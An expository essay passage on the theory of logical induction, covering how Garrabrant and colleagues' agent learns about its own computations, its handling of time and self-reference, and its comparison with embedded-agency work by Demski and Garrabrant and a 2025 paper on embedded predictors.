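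The agent learns about itself through the deductive process rather than by inspecting its list of beliefs. Its algorithm is a computation like any other, so the deductive process eventually proves what price the agent set on a given day, and traders that bet correctly on that price profit. The algorithm does not mark sentences about these prices as about the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input as a series of reports such as "#8517 is false", with no indication of what sentence 8517 means.

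### What the agent works out for itself

We can apply the four demands to the definitions in *Logical Induction*, although the paper does not discuss the contrast between internal and external accounts. The daily list of beliefs meets the demand for a finite state. The demand for cause is harder to judge, because the agent computes every change in its probabilities but receives its theorems from a feed.

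The algorithm does some of the deduction itself. Suppose the deductive process yields Otto's three sentences, p, p → q and q → r, on the same day. To check the traders' budgets, the algorithm goes through the assignments of truth and falsity that make all three true. In each of these, r is true, so a share in r counts as worth $1 that day, even if the deductive process has produced neither q nor r. The algorithm reaches r without first deriving q. It relies on the deductive process for anything that depends on more than the meanings of "not", "and" and "if … then".

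A designer could put the theorem prover and the pricing algorithm in the same machine, which would then do all its own deducing. The mathematics would not change, because the algorithm already runs the deductive process to find out each day's theorems. Whether the theorems come from outside therefore depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the agent. But the pricing algorithm still could not influence what the prover proved next. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not "think about what to think about", which Dudley would have to do with a train approaching.

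The agent is weakest in how it handles time. A "day" lasts as long as the algorithm needs, and the algorithm searches for prices by brute force. If the traders deal in 30 sentences, it considers about a billion combinations of truth and falsity to check a single candidate list of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. The agent's language also has no word for "now". The deductive process never withdraws a sentence, so it could not include "It is now day 5", which would be false a day later.

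The guarantees don't determine what the agent will know by any particular day either. If all its probabilities were set to zero on day 23 and it behaved as before on every other day, it would still meet the criterion. No computable rule can give, for every theorem, a day after which its probability stays above, say, 0.99. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any sentence was a theorem, which is impossible for theories of this strength.

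The agent does better on self-reference, at least in the long run. It has accurate beliefs about its present probabilities and expects its future probabilities to match them on average. But it cannot use this knowledge to give up on a question that has taken too long, because it does not choose what to work on.

### Thinking as part of the world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent might know the exact mathematical description of her universe and still be uncertain about most of its consequences, which include facts about her own thinking.

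Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt to extend Solomonoff induction to mathematical uncertainty. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis about what the agent will observe, and no computer can carry it out. In ordinary Bayesian testing, each hypothesis must assign probabilities to the possible observations, but the traders in logical induction don't have to. For example, if φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without predicting whether φ is true.

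A logical inductor is only partly embedded in its world. It can reason about its own computations because they are among the things its sentences describe. But nothing else in that world happens while it computes, because the next day does not begin until it has finished. A robot's world would keep changing during the hours it spent searching for prices.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) handles the circularity of self-prediction differently, by giving its predictor an oracle, an idealised source of answers. The oracle's answers must match what the predictor would compute with the oracle's help. The paper proves that such an oracle exists by finding a fixed point, which here means an oracle and predictor that agree with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues also rely on a fixed point, but their agent finds an approximate one by its own search, whereas this predictor gets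 its answers from the oracle.
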